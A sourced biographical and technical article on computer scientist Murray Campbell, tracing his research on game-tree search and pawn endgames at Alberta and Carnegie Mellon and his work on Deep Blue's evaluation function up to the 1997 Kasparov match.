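# Murray Campbell: From Alberta and Carnegie Mellon to IBM Research and Deep Blue

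## Who Murray Campbell is and how a chess program works

Murray Campbell is a Canadian computer scientist and one of the three main builders of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world chess champion, in May 1997. Deep Blue won the six-game match 3.5 to 2.5, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls. According to the Computer History Museum's *Murray Campbell, Deep Blue Team Member* (1997), Campbell programmed the evaluation function, which gives a chess position a numerical score. The Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* reported that he and his two closest colleagues on the project, Feng-hsiung Hsu and Joe Hoane, split the $100,000 Fredkin Prize, Carnegie Mellon University's award for the first computer to beat a world champion.

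### Career in outline

- 1979 and 1981: BSc and then MSc in computing science in Alberta, by the University of Alberta's own account.
- 1980s: doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, with work on several chess machines alongside it.
- Late 1989: move to IBM Research, the date in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, an interview with Campbell from 2017.
- 1996 and 1997: Deep Blue's two matches against Kasparov, a loss and then the famous win.
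- 1997 to 2021: various management posts at IBM Research, according to The Org's *Murray Campbell*, a page in an online staff directory.
- November 2022: Distinguished Research Scientist at IBM Research AI, the title in Baker (2022), in *Quantum Computing Summit 2022*.

Campbell more likely received his doctorate in 1987 than in 1988, though none of these sources is a Carnegie Mellon record. The IT History Society's *Murray Campbell* and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Murray Scott Campbell* both give 1987. The publication list in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Murray Campbell* has his thesis, *Chunking as an Abstraction Mechanism*, under 1988, and another version of the wiki biography gives 1987 for the degree and 1988 for the thesis. The university may simply have issued the thesis in 1988. The Org lists Campbell as a research associate at Carnegie Mellon from 1987 to 1989, a job that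 usually follows a doctorate. According to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), an article Campbell co-wrote, its four authors built Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, "while completing doctorates". That would suit a later date, but the phrase covers all four, and Hsu's thesis dates from 1990.

### From the chessboard to computer science

Campbell took up chess at 11 or 12. As a teenager he generally played at expert level, which is below master, he told Spicer (2006) in *Oral History of Murray Campbell*, an interview the Computer History Museum recorded in 2005. He won the Alberta provincial championship once and the junior championship a couple of times.

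The IT History Society puts Campbell's peak chess rating at around 2200, the threshold for a national master. An expert starts at 2000, and an average tournament player has a rating of around 1500. A player with a 200-point advantage can expect to score about three points out of every four.

Campbell's first chess computer, in the mid to late 1970s, was a Fidelity Chess Challenger, and its weakness frustrated him. On its deepest setting he would leave it overnight to find a single move, so a game took months, and it still played badly. Then, in his last year of high school, he went to an open house at the University of Alberta's computing science department and saw Tinkerbell, a chess program by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, running on an old PDP-11. He had also been considering physics and mathematics, but seeing a computer play chess tipped him towards computer science. He later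 played Tinkerbell himself as a student and found it better than the Chess Challenger but still not very good.

Chess programs overtook Campbell, probably in the early 1980s. He defended against them by exchanging as few pawns as possible. When the pawns are locked, there are fewer moves to calculate, and a human player can prepare an attack behind them over 10 or 20 moves without working out every line. He told Spicer that in an open position with many tactical possibilities, he could feel that there was no hope. Such positions favoured the programs because of how they choose their moves.

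### How a chess program chooses a move

On each turn, a chess program has to find the move that leads to the best result if the opponent also plays well. It builds a game tree, whose branches are all the sequences of moves and replies that can follow from the current position. One move by one side is a ply, so a move and the reply to it make two plies.

A program can almost never search the tree to the end of the game. Hsu and colleagues put the number of possible chess games at 10<sup>120</sup>, too many for any computer to work through. The program therefore stops after some number of plies and applies its evaluation function to the positions it has reached, using the scores in place of further search. A crude function might give 1 for checkmating the opponent, −1 for being checkmated and 0 for a draw. A useful one also counts the pieces and pawns on each side, then adds or subtracts for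 features such as pawn structure and control of the centre.

From these scores the program works backwards to the move it should make now. The method, minimax, comes from the theory of games that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built on it in his pioneering work on computer chess. If V(p) is the value of a position p, then:

- at the end of the search, V(p) is the score from the evaluation function;
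- where the program is to move, V(p) is the highest value among the positions one ply further on;
- where the opponent is to move, V(p) is the lowest of those values, because the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program.

Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer with less work by skipping branches that cannot change the choice of move. Suppose the program has two possible moves, the opponent has three replies to each, and the search stops there.

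| Program's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Second move | 2 | not examined | not examined | at most 2 |

The program starts with the first move and scores all three replies. The opponent would choose the lowest-scoring reply, so the first move guarantees a score of 3. The program then turns to the second move, where the first reply it checks scores 2. Because the opponent could choose that reply, the second move can't be worth more than 2, whatever the other two replies score. The program can therefore stop and choose the first move, having scored four positions instead of six.

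The method takes its name from two limits that the program updates as it searches. Alpha is the score the program can already guarantee, here 3, and beta is the matching limit the opponent can enforce. The first move and the reply worth 3 form the principal variation, the line of play the program currently rates best for both sides.

How much work the program saves depends on the order in which it looks at moves. Suppose it had started with the second move, and the two unexamined replies were worth 9 and 6. It would have had to score all three replies to find that the move was worth 2. It would then have had to score all three replies to the first move as well, because none of them is as low as 2, so it would have saved nothing.

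A typical chess position offers about 38 moves, so each further ply multiplies the number of positions by about 38. Alpha-beta search reduces that factor to about six, according to Hsu and colleagues, which is close to the square root of 38. The program needs only one good answer to reject a bad move, so with ideal move ordering the tree grows by a factor of about 38 every two plies instead of every ply. For b moves per position and an even number of plies d, a full search scores b<sup>d</sup> final positions, and an ideal alpha-beta search scores 2b<sup>d/2</sup> − 1. At four plies, with 38 moves per position, that is 2,085,136 positions against 2,887. No program orders its moves perfectly, since a program that could would not need to search. But according to Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001), most strong game programs come within a small constant factor of the ideal, with the help of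 techniques such as reordering moves and storing results for positions that have already come up.

Stopping the search at a fixed depth causes a different problem. Say a program looks exactly eight plies ahead and finds a line that ends by winning a knight for a pawn. If the opponent can take a knight back on the ninth ply, the program cannot detect this and will play for a gain that does not exist. Programmers call this the horizon effect. To reduce it, they add a quiescence search, an extra stage that typically follows only captures until the position is stable enough to score.

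A programmer can thus strengthen a program through deeper search or better evaluation, and either would be enough if it were perfect. A program that could search every game to its end would need no judgement, and one with perfect judgement would need to search only one ply. In ordinary software, each pattern added to the evaluation function slows the search a little, which weakens the program's tactics. Campbell did not think search and knowledge were clearly separate, because deciding where to search more deeply also takes knowledge of chess.

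### Chess as a test of artificial intelligence

Chess attracted AI researchers partly because of its reputation as the supreme game of wits. In 1950, Shannon gave more practical reasons for choosing it: the rules and the goal are exact, the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless, and playing against people gives a clear measure of a machine's ability. Jonathan Schaeffer, who studies games at the University of Alberta, told Lyle (2019), in *Deep Blue C:\\*, that chess was to AI research what the fruit fly is to genetics, because it offered a simple environment for experiments, with fixed rules, no element of chance and nothing hidden. Campbell made much the same point to Scientific American, adding that even with all those simplifications, the field needed 50 years to beat the world champion.

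People disagreed about what a win would prove. Some argued that a successful chess machine would show that thinking can be modelled, others that chess does not involve thinking. Hsu and colleagues described both views in 1990 without endorsing either. They expected a match against Kasparov to show only whether the collective effort of many people could outdo the most able individual.

Programmers had a similar disagreement. One camp wanted chess computers to play as humans do, perhaps by reasoning explicitly about their moves. The other, the engineering camp, accepted whatever worked. It took the lead in the 1970s, when each additional ply turned out to add about 200 rating points. David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University switched to brute-force search, which examines every legal move to some depth, and found that it beat their own carefully engineered, knowledge-based program.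 Campbell told Spicer that this was in some sense a step back for AI, because researchers had hoped to use games to study human thought. But Schaeffer, in a presentation for the *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991) at a major AI conference, listed the power of brute-force search among chess's important contributions to the field. The panel also included a proposal for a tournament in which people could not tailor the evaluation functions, to encourage programs that learn.

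Learning played a small part in chess programs when Campbell joined IBM in 1989. The dominant approach combined fast search with chess knowledge that people had written into the program. Campbell told Scientific American that machine learning for games was then too primitive to help much with Deep Blue. The hardware could not support large neural networks, and nobody clearly understood that very large data sets would be worth building.

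Deep Thought was a partial exception. Its evaluation function had about 120 adjustable parameters, which the team tuned automatically by searching for the values that made its choice of moves best match those masters had played in 900 sample games. People still decided which features of a position counted, and the automatic procedure set only their weights.

### The people he worked with

Campbell told Spicer that very few people in computer chess were top performers in both chess and computing, and that most were very good at one and at least adequate at the other. He named Hans Berliner, his doctoral adviser at Carnegie Mellon, as an exception. Berliner was a former world champion in correspondence chess, which people play by post, and he led the work on the chess machine HiTech with Carl Ebeling. Tony Marsland had earlier supervised Campbell's master's thesis at Alberta. Marsland's own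 chess program, AWIT, was among the better known ones of the 1970s.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, an electrical engineer by training, designed the chess chips, processors built only for chess, first at Carnegie Mellon and then at IBM. Thomas Anantharaman came from Carnegie Mellon's speech-recognition group and wrote most of the software for Deep Thought's host computer. Hsu began the Deep Thought project, worked on it full-time and was the system's architect, so the University of Alberta's profile of Campbell is wrong to describe it as Campbell's own program. Campbell maintained its opening book, the stored moves for the start of the game, and wrote part of the software behind its evaluation function. Joe Hoane joined the group at IBM. According to the Computer History Museum's *The core Deep Blue team* (1997), his task was to develop Deep Blue's parallel search algorithms, which divide one search among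 many processors.

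## Research on chess search at Alberta and Carnegie Mellon, 1978 to 1989

Campbell had studied how to divide one search among many processors about ten years before Hoane took up the problem at IBM. Around 1978, he and two other Alberta undergraduates wrote a simple chess program that did not play very well. He then took a summer job with Marsland and stayed on to write a master's thesis on searching game trees in parallel. Marsland's program ran on a mainframe, but Campbell told Spicer that they were thinking ahead to large parallel machines, which would need efficient ways to divide the work.

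### Why a search is hard to share out

According to Marsland and Campbell's *Parallel Search of Strongly Ordered Game Trees* (1982), giving each of 40 legal moves to its own processor speeds up the search by an average factor of only seven.

This is because alpha-beta search can't skip anything until it has a score to compare against. If two processors had started on the two moves in the earlier example at the same time, the second would not have had the first move's score of 3 and would have scored all three replies.

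Marsland and Campbell put the effective number of moves per position under alpha-beta search at seven for a typical tree with 40 moves per position. One processor searching D plies therefore examines about 7<sup>D</sup> final positions. Each of the 40 processors has one ply fewer to search, or about 7<sup>D−1</sup> positions, so the group finishes about seven times faster. The rest of the extra computing power goes into branches that a single processor would skip.

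Processors can send each other better bounds as they find them, but then they spend more time communicating. In a 1978 thesis at Carnegie Mellon, G. Baudet explored another approach, in which all the processors search the same tree, each for a score in a different range. The expected speedup levels off at a factor of five or six, however many processors are used, because even the processor with the right range has to search the minimum tree that alpha-beta requires.

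### Principal variation search

Marsland and Campbell looked for savings in the fact that good chess programs usually try the best move first. Principal variation search takes advantage of this as follows:

1. The program searches the first move fully and gets a score, say 30 hundredths of a pawn.
2. It searches each other move only to find out whether that move scores more than 30. To do this it sets alpha to 30 and beta to 31, a minimal window. Scores are whole numbers, so none can fall between the two limits, and the program can cut off branches very early.
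3. If a move scores 30 or less, the program rejects it without finding its exact value.
4. If a move scores more, the program searches it again with a wider window to get the true score. That move then starts the new principal variation.

The program repeats the procedure at each position along the first line it examines. If the first move is usually best, it rarely needs the second search in step 4. If the moves are poorly ordered, it may examine more positions than ordinary alpha-beta search.

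Programs improve their move ordering with iterative deepening, in which they search to one ply, then two, then three, and start each round with the best line from the round before. They also store results for recurring positions in a transposition table. In Marsland and Campbell's experience, principal variation search was about 13 percent faster than aspiration search, an existing method that starts with a narrow window around the expected score.

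To measure how much ordering matters, they compared simulated trees with the theoretical best case. The earlier formula for that case covered only an even number of plies. For any number of plies D and W moves per position, alpha-beta search must score at least

W<sup>⌈D/2⌉</sup> + W<sup>⌊D/2⌋</sup> − 1

final positions, where the brackets mean rounding D/2 up and then down. With 24 moves and four plies, that is 24<sup>2</sup> + 24<sup>2</sup> − 1 = 1,151. A full search scores 24<sup>4</sup>, or 331,776.

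| Order of moves, 24 moves and 4 plies | Final positions scored |
|---|---|
| Perfect order | 1,151 |
| Strong order, average of 100 trials | 2,946 |
| Random order, average of 100 trials | 10,425 |
| Full search without alpha-beta | 331,776 |

*A Survey of Enhancements to the Alpha-Beta Algorithm* (Marsland and Campbell, 1981) defines a strongly ordered tree as one in which the first move is best 70 percent of the time and the best move is in the first quarter of the list 90 percent of the time. Marsland and Campbell admitted that this definition was arbitrary, but they meant it to resemble the trees that chess programs of the day produced. They also proposed, as a rule of thumb, that searching a strongly ordered tree with more than 20 moves per position and more than four plies involves about twice as many terminal positions as the best case. With 24 moves per position and five plies, the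 best case is 14,399 terminal positions, and their simulations averaged about 28,500.

In *A Study of Enhancements to the Alpha-Beta Algorithm*, Marsland (1983) next tested several search methods on 23 real chess positions, using a version of Tinkerbell, the program Campbell had seen at the open house. He estimated that a perfect search could still reduce the number of final positions by a factor of about 1.2 at three and five plies, and about 2.5 at four and six. A single position took 28 percent of the effort in one of the six-ply tests. Its principal variation changed between four and five plies, so the shallower search had been a poor guide to the deeper one. With so few positions, one such case could noticeably shift the averages.

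Marsland and Campbell gave principal variation search its name, but Raphael Finkel and John Philip Fishburn had already published the routine in 1980 as Palphabeta. Fishburn called it Calphabeta in his 1981 thesis. Marsland and Campbell still used the name Palphabeta in their 1981 survey and introduced the new one in 1982.

The idea may be older than these publications. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Principal Variation Search* quotes the chess programmer Robert Hyatt, who recalled in 2009 that he and Campbell had discussed it at a 1978 computer chess event in Washington. Hyatt tried it in his own program at the event. Most chess programs now use principal variation search or NegaScout, a nearly identical method that Alexander Reinefeld developed independently.

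### Splitting the search along the principal variation

Campbell's master's thesis applied the same reasoning to parallel machines. His method, PV-splitting, first follows the principal variation to establish a good bound. The processors then divide up the alternatives, and each compares its share against that bound.

The method also puts extra processors where they help. After a bad move, the opponent needs only one good reply to refute it, so searching several replies at once is wasteful. After that reply, the program must search all of its own moves to show that none rescues the position, so it can safely divide them among processors.

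Marsland and Campbell compared PV-splitting with Finkel and Fishburn's tree splitting, in which a master processor assigns branches to the other processors as they become free. They simulated strongly ordered trees with 24 moves and four plies, counting one unit of time for each position processed.

| Processors under one master | Time with tree splitting | Time with PV-splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,700 | 2,264 |
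| 4 | 2,030 | 1,425 |
| 8 | 1,859 | 1,084 |

Going from two processors to eight made PV-splitting about twice as fast but tree splitting less than 50% faster. Tree splitting improved to 1,172 units when the eight searching processors were at the bottom of a three-level hierarchy, which nearly closed the gap. The simulation ignored communication overhead. Marsland and Campbell called the figures preliminary and thought a proper study would probably need a working chess program.

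Campbell told Spicer that Deep Blue's search had moved far beyond his thesis. The underlying problem of allocating work efficiently remained, now with roughly 500 processors.

### Chunking and the pawn endings

Campbell went to Carnegie Mellon because he knew Berliner's publications and wanted to keep working in the area. His doctoral research on chunking was separate from the work on parallel search, and he considered it closer to traditional AI. He divided a problem into parts that interact only slightly, solved each part and combined the solutions. He was mainly interested in how to combine them.

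Endings with only kings and pawns suited this approach. Pawns move straight ahead unless they capture, so groups on opposite sides of the board have little effect on each other. The kings connect the groups because they can move from one to the other.

Campbell and Berliner built a program called Chunker for a subset of these endings. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chunker*, the program divided a position into chunks, each a group of pawns and a king that it could treat as fairly independent. It looked up each chunk in a library that covered one fixed set of pieces and listed the properties of every arrangement of them. It used these properties to evaluate the whole position and to choose moves.

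The program's specialities included the Szén position, in which each side has a king and three neighbouring pawns, with the two groups of pawns on opposite wings. The position contains two chunks of the same kind, each a king facing three enemy pawns that no other pawn can stop. As a simplified illustration, suppose the library recorded how many moves each group needed to get a pawn to the far end of the board. The program could compare the two numbers to determine which side would win the race, without searching all the moves in between.

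The libraries greatly reduced the amount of searching. In the abstract of *Using Chunking to Solve Chess Pawn Endgames* (1984), Berliner and Campbell estimated that the best ordinary chess programs would need to search 45 plies, taking around 10<sup>13</sup> years of computer time, to solve the hardest problem in Chunker's domain. Chunker solved it in one minute with an 18-ply search. It also found two mistakes in the chess literature and helped Berliner and Campbell discover a new theorem about these endings, which players had studied for more than 300 years.

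The method had limits even within pawn endings. Some chunks, such as those with two pawns of one colour on the same file, were so complex and rare that complete libraries would have needed an unrealistic amount of memory. The program would have to analyse these chunks during play and keep the results temporarily.

Campbell told Spicer in their interview that chunking gave very good results when brute-force analysis could handle each part, but did not scale to other areas as well as he and Berliner had hoped. Chunking is harder to apply to an ordinary chess position, where a queen or bishop can cross the board in one move and few groups of pieces are independent. General search eventually became strong enough for the Szén position too. A 2016 forum post listed on the wiki reported that Stockfish, a free chess program, had solved it in 15 seconds.

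### Searching some moves more deeply and others less

While at Carnegie Mellon, Campbell also worked on where a program should spend its search time, since some lines matter much more than others.

Singular extensions, which Campbell developed with Anantharaman and Hsu, give more search time to forced lines. Hsu traced the idea to a 1986 tournament game between the programs Bebe and Lachex. For a long stretch, each side had only one good move per turn, and neither program's search showed who would come out ahead until Bebe's position was already lost. Afterwards Tony Scherzer, Bebe's programmer, remarked to Hsu and others that selective extensions had replaced the old idea of selective pruning.

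A program can't tell in advance which moves are forced, so it has to test for them. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions* describes the method. The program subtracts a sizeable margin from the best move's score, then searches the alternatives less deeply with a minimal window to see whether any reaches this lower score. If none does, the best move is singular, and the program searches it again more deeply. For example, if the best move scores 50 and the margin is 40, every alternative must score below 10 for the best move to be singular.

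These tests took time, but there was a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. Günther Schrüfer showed in his 1988 thesis that if too many positions in a tree depend on a single move, a deeper brute-force search can give worse results than a shallower one. In a simplified game where every final position is a win or a loss, this can be avoided only if fewer than one in B positions off the principal variation depend on a single move, where B is the number of moves available. A typical middle-game position has 36 available moves, which puts the limit just under 3 percent.

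Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu reported encouraging results on tactical positions in 1988 and used the method in ChipTest and Deep Thought. Better evidence of its value came in 2009, when Stockfish adopted a restricted version. According to the chess programmer Larry Kaufman, this was apparently the main reason for a large jump in the program's strength.

Campbell and Gordon Goetsch, another Carnegie Mellon researcher, studied the null move, which can save work on lines that are already clearly good. The program lets the side to move pass, then searches the opponent's replies to a reduced depth. If the side that passed still scores high enough for a cutoff, a real move would normally do at least as well, so the program can skip the rest of the branch. The pass can also reveal what the opponent threatens to do with a free turn. Goetsch and Campbell published their experiments in 1988 and 1990,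 about when the null move became popular in microcomputer chess programs.

The shortcut assumes that moving is at least as good as passing. It fails in zugzwang, a position where any move is worse than passing. Zugzwang is especially common in king-and-pawn endings, which Campbell had studied for his doctorate. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (2008) offered a partial remedy in which the program continues with a shallower search after a successful pass instead of stopping at once. This method detected most cases of zugzwang and on average produced a smaller tree with better tactical play than the standard method. Deep Blue did not use null moves for pruning.

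### HiTech, ChipTest and Deep Thought

Campbell worked on two competing chess machines alongside his doctorate. He belonged to the team of four or five who designed and built the older one, HiTech, under Berliner and Ebeling. He helped program and test it and worked on its opening book. In a 1988 passage quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki, Berliner called him "my alter-ego" in discussions of chess ideas. HiTech became the first program to reach senior master level, with a US rating above 2400.

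HiTech generated legal moves with 64 processors, one for each square of the board. Hsu put a complete move generator on one chip. His later slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, describe a chip that also had a cell for each square, in an 8-by-8 array, so the main difference was that one chip held the whole board. This made it easier to add more processors, and Campbell thought Hsu's architecture was better in some ways.

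Hsu's work began in 1985 as a one-person student project, according to the same slides. Other graduate students joined him, but the team had no faculty member. They scrounged parts from around the department and borrowed a workstation for their first machine, ChipTest. It searched about 500,000 positions a second but had a very simple evaluation function. Deep Thought followed in 1988, searching about 700,000 positions a second with a more comprehensive evaluation function.

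Campbell told Spicer that he believed he was the only person on both teams. There was some tension between the groups, and being caught in the middle was sometimes uncomfortable. He also carried ideas between them, particularly about evaluation. Some search methods from ChipTest and Deep Thought ended up in HiTech, including singular extensions, which Campbell added himself.

Campbell eventually saw that Deep Thought was giving better results and that HiTech was harder to expand. Hsu (1999) reports in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that Deep Thought achieved a US rating above 2650 over 25 consecutive games.

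### The games against Larsen, Denker and Kasparov

In 1988 Deep Thought defeated the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen at a large open tournament on the US West Coast. It was the first time a computer had beaten a grandmaster in tournament play. People sometimes confuse this with another machine's win over a grandmaster. Campbell called the tournament Deep Thought's "coming out" party because it was the machine's first chance to face really strong players.

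HiTech beat Arnold Denker in a separate match. Campbell said that Denker was well past his prime and had received the grandmaster title for earlier achievements, not by qualifying in the usual way. Denker was therefore a much weaker opponent than Larsen, who still competed at grandmaster level.

In October 1989 Kasparov played two games against Deep Thought in New York and won both. Campbell had no doubt that Kasparov had expected to win. Campbell told Spicer that a grandmaster might occasionally lose a game of speed chess to a computer but was not in much trouble in a serious tournament game. The computer magazine COMPUTE! (1990) quoted Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery as predicting that a computer would be world champion within four years. In November 1989 Deep Thought only tied for first place with HiTech at the North American computer championship in Reno.

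## Giving Deep Blue its chess knowledge at IBM, 1989 to 1997

### Why IBM hired the group

IBM managers learned about Deep Thought from Peter Brown, an employee who had taken time off to do a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon while the students who built it were there. IBM became interested in hiring the students to build the next machine, and Campbell and Hsu joined in 1989.

The project ran for seven years without direct revenue. Campbell told Spicer that IBM Research probably wanted the team members whatever they worked on. Chess also gave the company a way to study parallel algorithms, and a win would bring it prestige. In his 2017 interview with Scientific American, Campbell said IBM also wanted to know whether the very best players had some ability that computers would be unable to match for the foreseeable future. The team expected to beat those players within a few years, while other researchers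 expected it to take decades.

Campbell told IDG News Service in 2017 that building and improving the machine was his job from his arrival until the 1997 match. The team came up with the name Deep Blue about a year after he joined.

### From Deep Thought 2 to the 1996 match

*Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) estimated how fast a machine would have to be to play Kasparov on equal terms. It put his rating about 350 points above Deep Thought's, then added 200 points because he had studied all the machine's games, for a gap of 550. At about 200 points per ply, closing the gap would take roughly three more plies. Each ply requires about six times the speed, so three require about 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times. Deep Thought searched 700,000 positions a second, so the target was about 150 million. The estimate assumed that each extra ply would keep adding as much strength as before.

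They first built an interim machine, Deep Thought 2, which they completed in 1991. With 14 processors, it searched 3 to 5 million positions a second and played about 200 rating points below Kasparov's level. The team learned from it that they had to fill gaps in long-range chess knowledge explicitly in the hardware, and that a deeper search should also be more selective.

Hoane joined in late 1990 and took over the search code after the first version of the Deep Thought 2 software. Hsu then started on a new chess chip. Campbell worked mainly on the evaluation function, but also on the opening book and the search, and he helped design and run tests of the chip. C. J. Tan managed the team.

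Hsu had designed the old chip, which only generated moves, in about six months. The new one took more than three years because it was a complete chess machine, with its own evaluation function and search control. In 1995 the team planned to put 1,024 of these chips in a purpose-built rack. They later decided to plug them into an IBM SP, an existing parallel computer, and Campbell was relieved that they did not have to design the whole system.

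The 1996 machine had 216 chess chips. The final versions arrived only three weeks before the match in Philadelphia, and programming errors caused crashes during play. Deep Blue still won the first game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion under regular time controls. Kasparov then won three games and drew two, taking the match 4–2.

One of those losses came in game 5, after the team declined Kasparov's draw offer at move 23 because neither side had a clear advantage. "If we'd won everybody would have said we were brilliant," Campbell said in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, an interview from three weeks after the match. He also said the team had been reluctant to change the program between games because they had no time to test changes properly.

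### Thousands of patterns in hardware

Hsu (1999) concluded from the defeat that speed alone was not enough. Kasparov had found gaps in the machine's chess knowledge and exploited them in the last two games. For the rematch, the team redesigned the chip to hold as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible and made speed the second priority.

This knowledge consisted of patterns that the chip could detect, such as a trapped piece or a weakness in the pawns sheltering a king. The 1996 chip had a few thousand patterns and the 1997 chip about 8,000. The patterns were part of the circuitry, so the team could not add any to a finished chip and could change only what each one was worth and when it counted. If the team needed the machine to recognise something else, Campbell had to approximate it with the existing patterns.

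In return, the chip checked all its patterns in parallel, in a fixed amount of time, so the patterns the team added between 1996 and 1997 did not slow the search, as they would have in ordinary software.

The right value for a pattern often depends on the rest of the position. A rook, for example, usually gains from standing on a file, or column of the board, that has no pawns in its way. Deep Blue's "rooks on files" table combined five properties, which had 2, 4, 2, 4 and 3 possible values. With an entry for every combination, the table had

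2 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 192 entries.

Giving each property a separate bonus would have required only 2 + 4 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 15 numbers. But separate bonuses can't represent a property that matters only when another is present, such as an open file that is worth little because the rook has nothing to attack on it. The larger table could, but it had many more values to set, and one more yes-or-no property would have doubled it to 384 entries.

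King safety was more complicated still. Before the king had castled, the chip calculated three scores: one for castling on each side and one for staying in the centre. It then combined them:

king safety = w<sub>1</sub>K + w<sub>2</sub>Q + w<sub>3</sub>C

Here K, Q and C are the scores for the king's side, the queen's side and the centre. The weights depended on how easily the king could castle and on which of the three places was safest, so a strong shelter on one side counted for less if the king would have trouble getting there.

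To save time, the chip began with a fast evaluation of the largest and simplest terms, which took one clock cycle. It ran the slow evaluation only when the fast score was not enough. The slow evaluation scanned the board file by file and took 11 cycles. At realistic search depths, only about 15 percent of positions needed it.

### Finding the cause of a suspicious move

Campbell and his colleagues set the first values from their experience with Deep Thought. In 1996 they did not yet know how to use some of the patterns and gave them no value. They had limited help from grandmasters before the 1996 match, but in August of that year the grandmaster Joel Benjamin began working full-time to test the machine and develop its chess knowledge.

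The work followed a daily cycle:

1. Benjamin played against the machine and watched the principal variation it printed during its search. He sent the team notes on suspicious moves, including ones that appeared there for only an instant and that the machine never played.
2. The team looked for the cause. The fault could lie in the search or in the evaluation function, or Benjamin could be wrong about the move.
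3. If the evaluation was at fault, they changed the value of a pattern or the circumstances in which it counted.
4. Every so often they reran a large set of test positions to make sure that the machine still solved those it had solved before.

Campbell told Spicer that this was slow and painful and took up the vast majority of his time. Several times the team thought a bug had caused a move, then found after a long investigation that every alternative was worse. Real errors could also be hard to notice, because even with serious mistakes in the code, the search usually found a reasonable move. It still counted material and the other factors correctly.

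Commercial chess programs were too weak to help. In 40 games against them, using either a single chip or a small version of the machine called Deep Blue Jr., the team lost only two points. Hsu warned against concluding much from this, because the chips kept exploiting the same positional weaknesses. Deep Blue Jr.'s results against the project's grandmasters were more informative. The grandmasters' ratings averaged in the high 2500s, and Deep Blue Jr. outscored them by more than three to one, which suggested that its own rating was above 2700.

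The team also tried automatic tuning, as they had with Deep Thought. The large number of values made this very difficult, but the results gave them some guidance.

### The extended book

Campbell worked with Benjamin on the opening book, according to the Computer History Museum. The book held only a few thousand positions because preparing each one took time and skill. In 1991 the team had introduced the extended book, which drew on a database of grandmaster games to cover many more positions. The database held 700,000 games by the time of Deep Blue.

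For each position from roughly the first 30 moves of these games, the system scored the moves that grandmasters had played. A move scored higher if strong players had chosen it often, recently and with good results. Comments by chess writers also affected the score. If the opening book had an entry for the position, Deep Blue used it. Otherwise it looked in the extended book, applied the bonuses or penalties it found there to the moves, and searched.

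In one example, an opening move received a bonus of 10 points, or a tenth of a pawn. If the search alone valued that move at 22 and another at 28, the bonus would raise the first to 32, and Deep Blue would play it. If the search valued the other move at 40, Deep Blue would play that one instead. Grandmaster experience could therefore decide a close choice, but the search could still find something better. The largest bonuses were worth half a pawn, and in some positions a very large bonus let the machine play a move without searching, which saved time for later.

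In 1996, a configuration error left Deep Blue without its opening book throughout game 2 against Kasparov, but the extended book kept it within established opening theory until Kasparov played a new move at move 13. Deep Blue came out of the opening with a respectable position but lost the game.

### The 1997 match

The rematch took place in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997. Deep Blue now had 480 chess chips, controlled by 30 general-purpose processors. In a typical 12-ply search, software on those processors handled the first eight plies and the chips handled the last four. The software examined less than 1 percent of the positions, but it chose which lines to search more deeply, partly by using a revised form of singular extensions. The search could reach about 40 plies along forcing lines.

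The machine searched an average of 126 million positions a second, below the target of 150 million. Hsu gave a sustained speed of 200 million, and Campbell has put the speed at 100 to 200 million, depending on the position.

Kasparov won game 1, Deep Blue won game 2, and the next three games were draws. Game 6 lasted only 19 moves and less than an hour. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report on the match by Schaeffer and Plaat, says Kasparov probably played two familiar opening moves in the wrong order. Campbell considered the whole choice of opening poor, because it let Deep Blue give up a knight for a huge attack when Kasparov's best chance was to keep the position closed. Campbell had thought a drawn match the most likely result, and going into the last game he still expected one, followed by a rematch.

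A team member had to sit at the board and play the machine's moves. A photograph in the Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue team members Murray Campbell and Feng-Hsiung Hsu* shows Campbell in that seat at the start of the 1996 match. The clearest picture from 1997, in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, shows Hsu sitting opposite Kasparov as Kasparov resigned game 2. These images don't establish whether Campbell also played the machine's moves that year.

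Deep Blue chose its own moves, but the two sides had agreed that people could decide about draws. Campbell explained that Deep Blue might otherwise have played on for hours in a position that any grandmaster knew was drawn. The team could also change the program between games, and this time they adjusted the values of some patterns. They had considered having Deep Blue answer every move within five or ten seconds, to keep Kasparov under constant pressure, but were too scared to try it.

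### The disputes over games 1 and 2

After game 3, Kasparov suggested that people might have chosen some of Deep Blue's moves in game 2. He could not understand how a machine could find the quiet bishop move on move 37 and then overlook what he considered an easy draw at the end. Kasparov had resigned without seeing the draw himself.

Schaeffer and Plaat thought the explanation was obvious to chess programmers. Deep Blue had been planning a queen move that won material, but a deeper search showed that Kasparov would get good play in return, and the move's score fell. The program was designed to take extra time in such cases, so it searched for about 15 minutes instead of the usual three. It found that the bishop move kept the gains without giving Kasparov that play. The drawing line was a few plies too deep for it to find.

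Campbell said he was "livid" at the suggestion of cheating. In 2005 he told Spicer that modern programs, given enough time, could reproduce practically every move Deep Blue had played. This undermines Kasparov's argument that no computer could have found the bishop move, though it isn't direct evidence of what happened during the game. IBM denied that anyone had intervened during play. But it delayed releasing Deep Blue's detailed logs until after it had retired the machine, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, and it refused Kasparov a rematch. Campbell said the team had achieved its goal and wanted to move on to other research.

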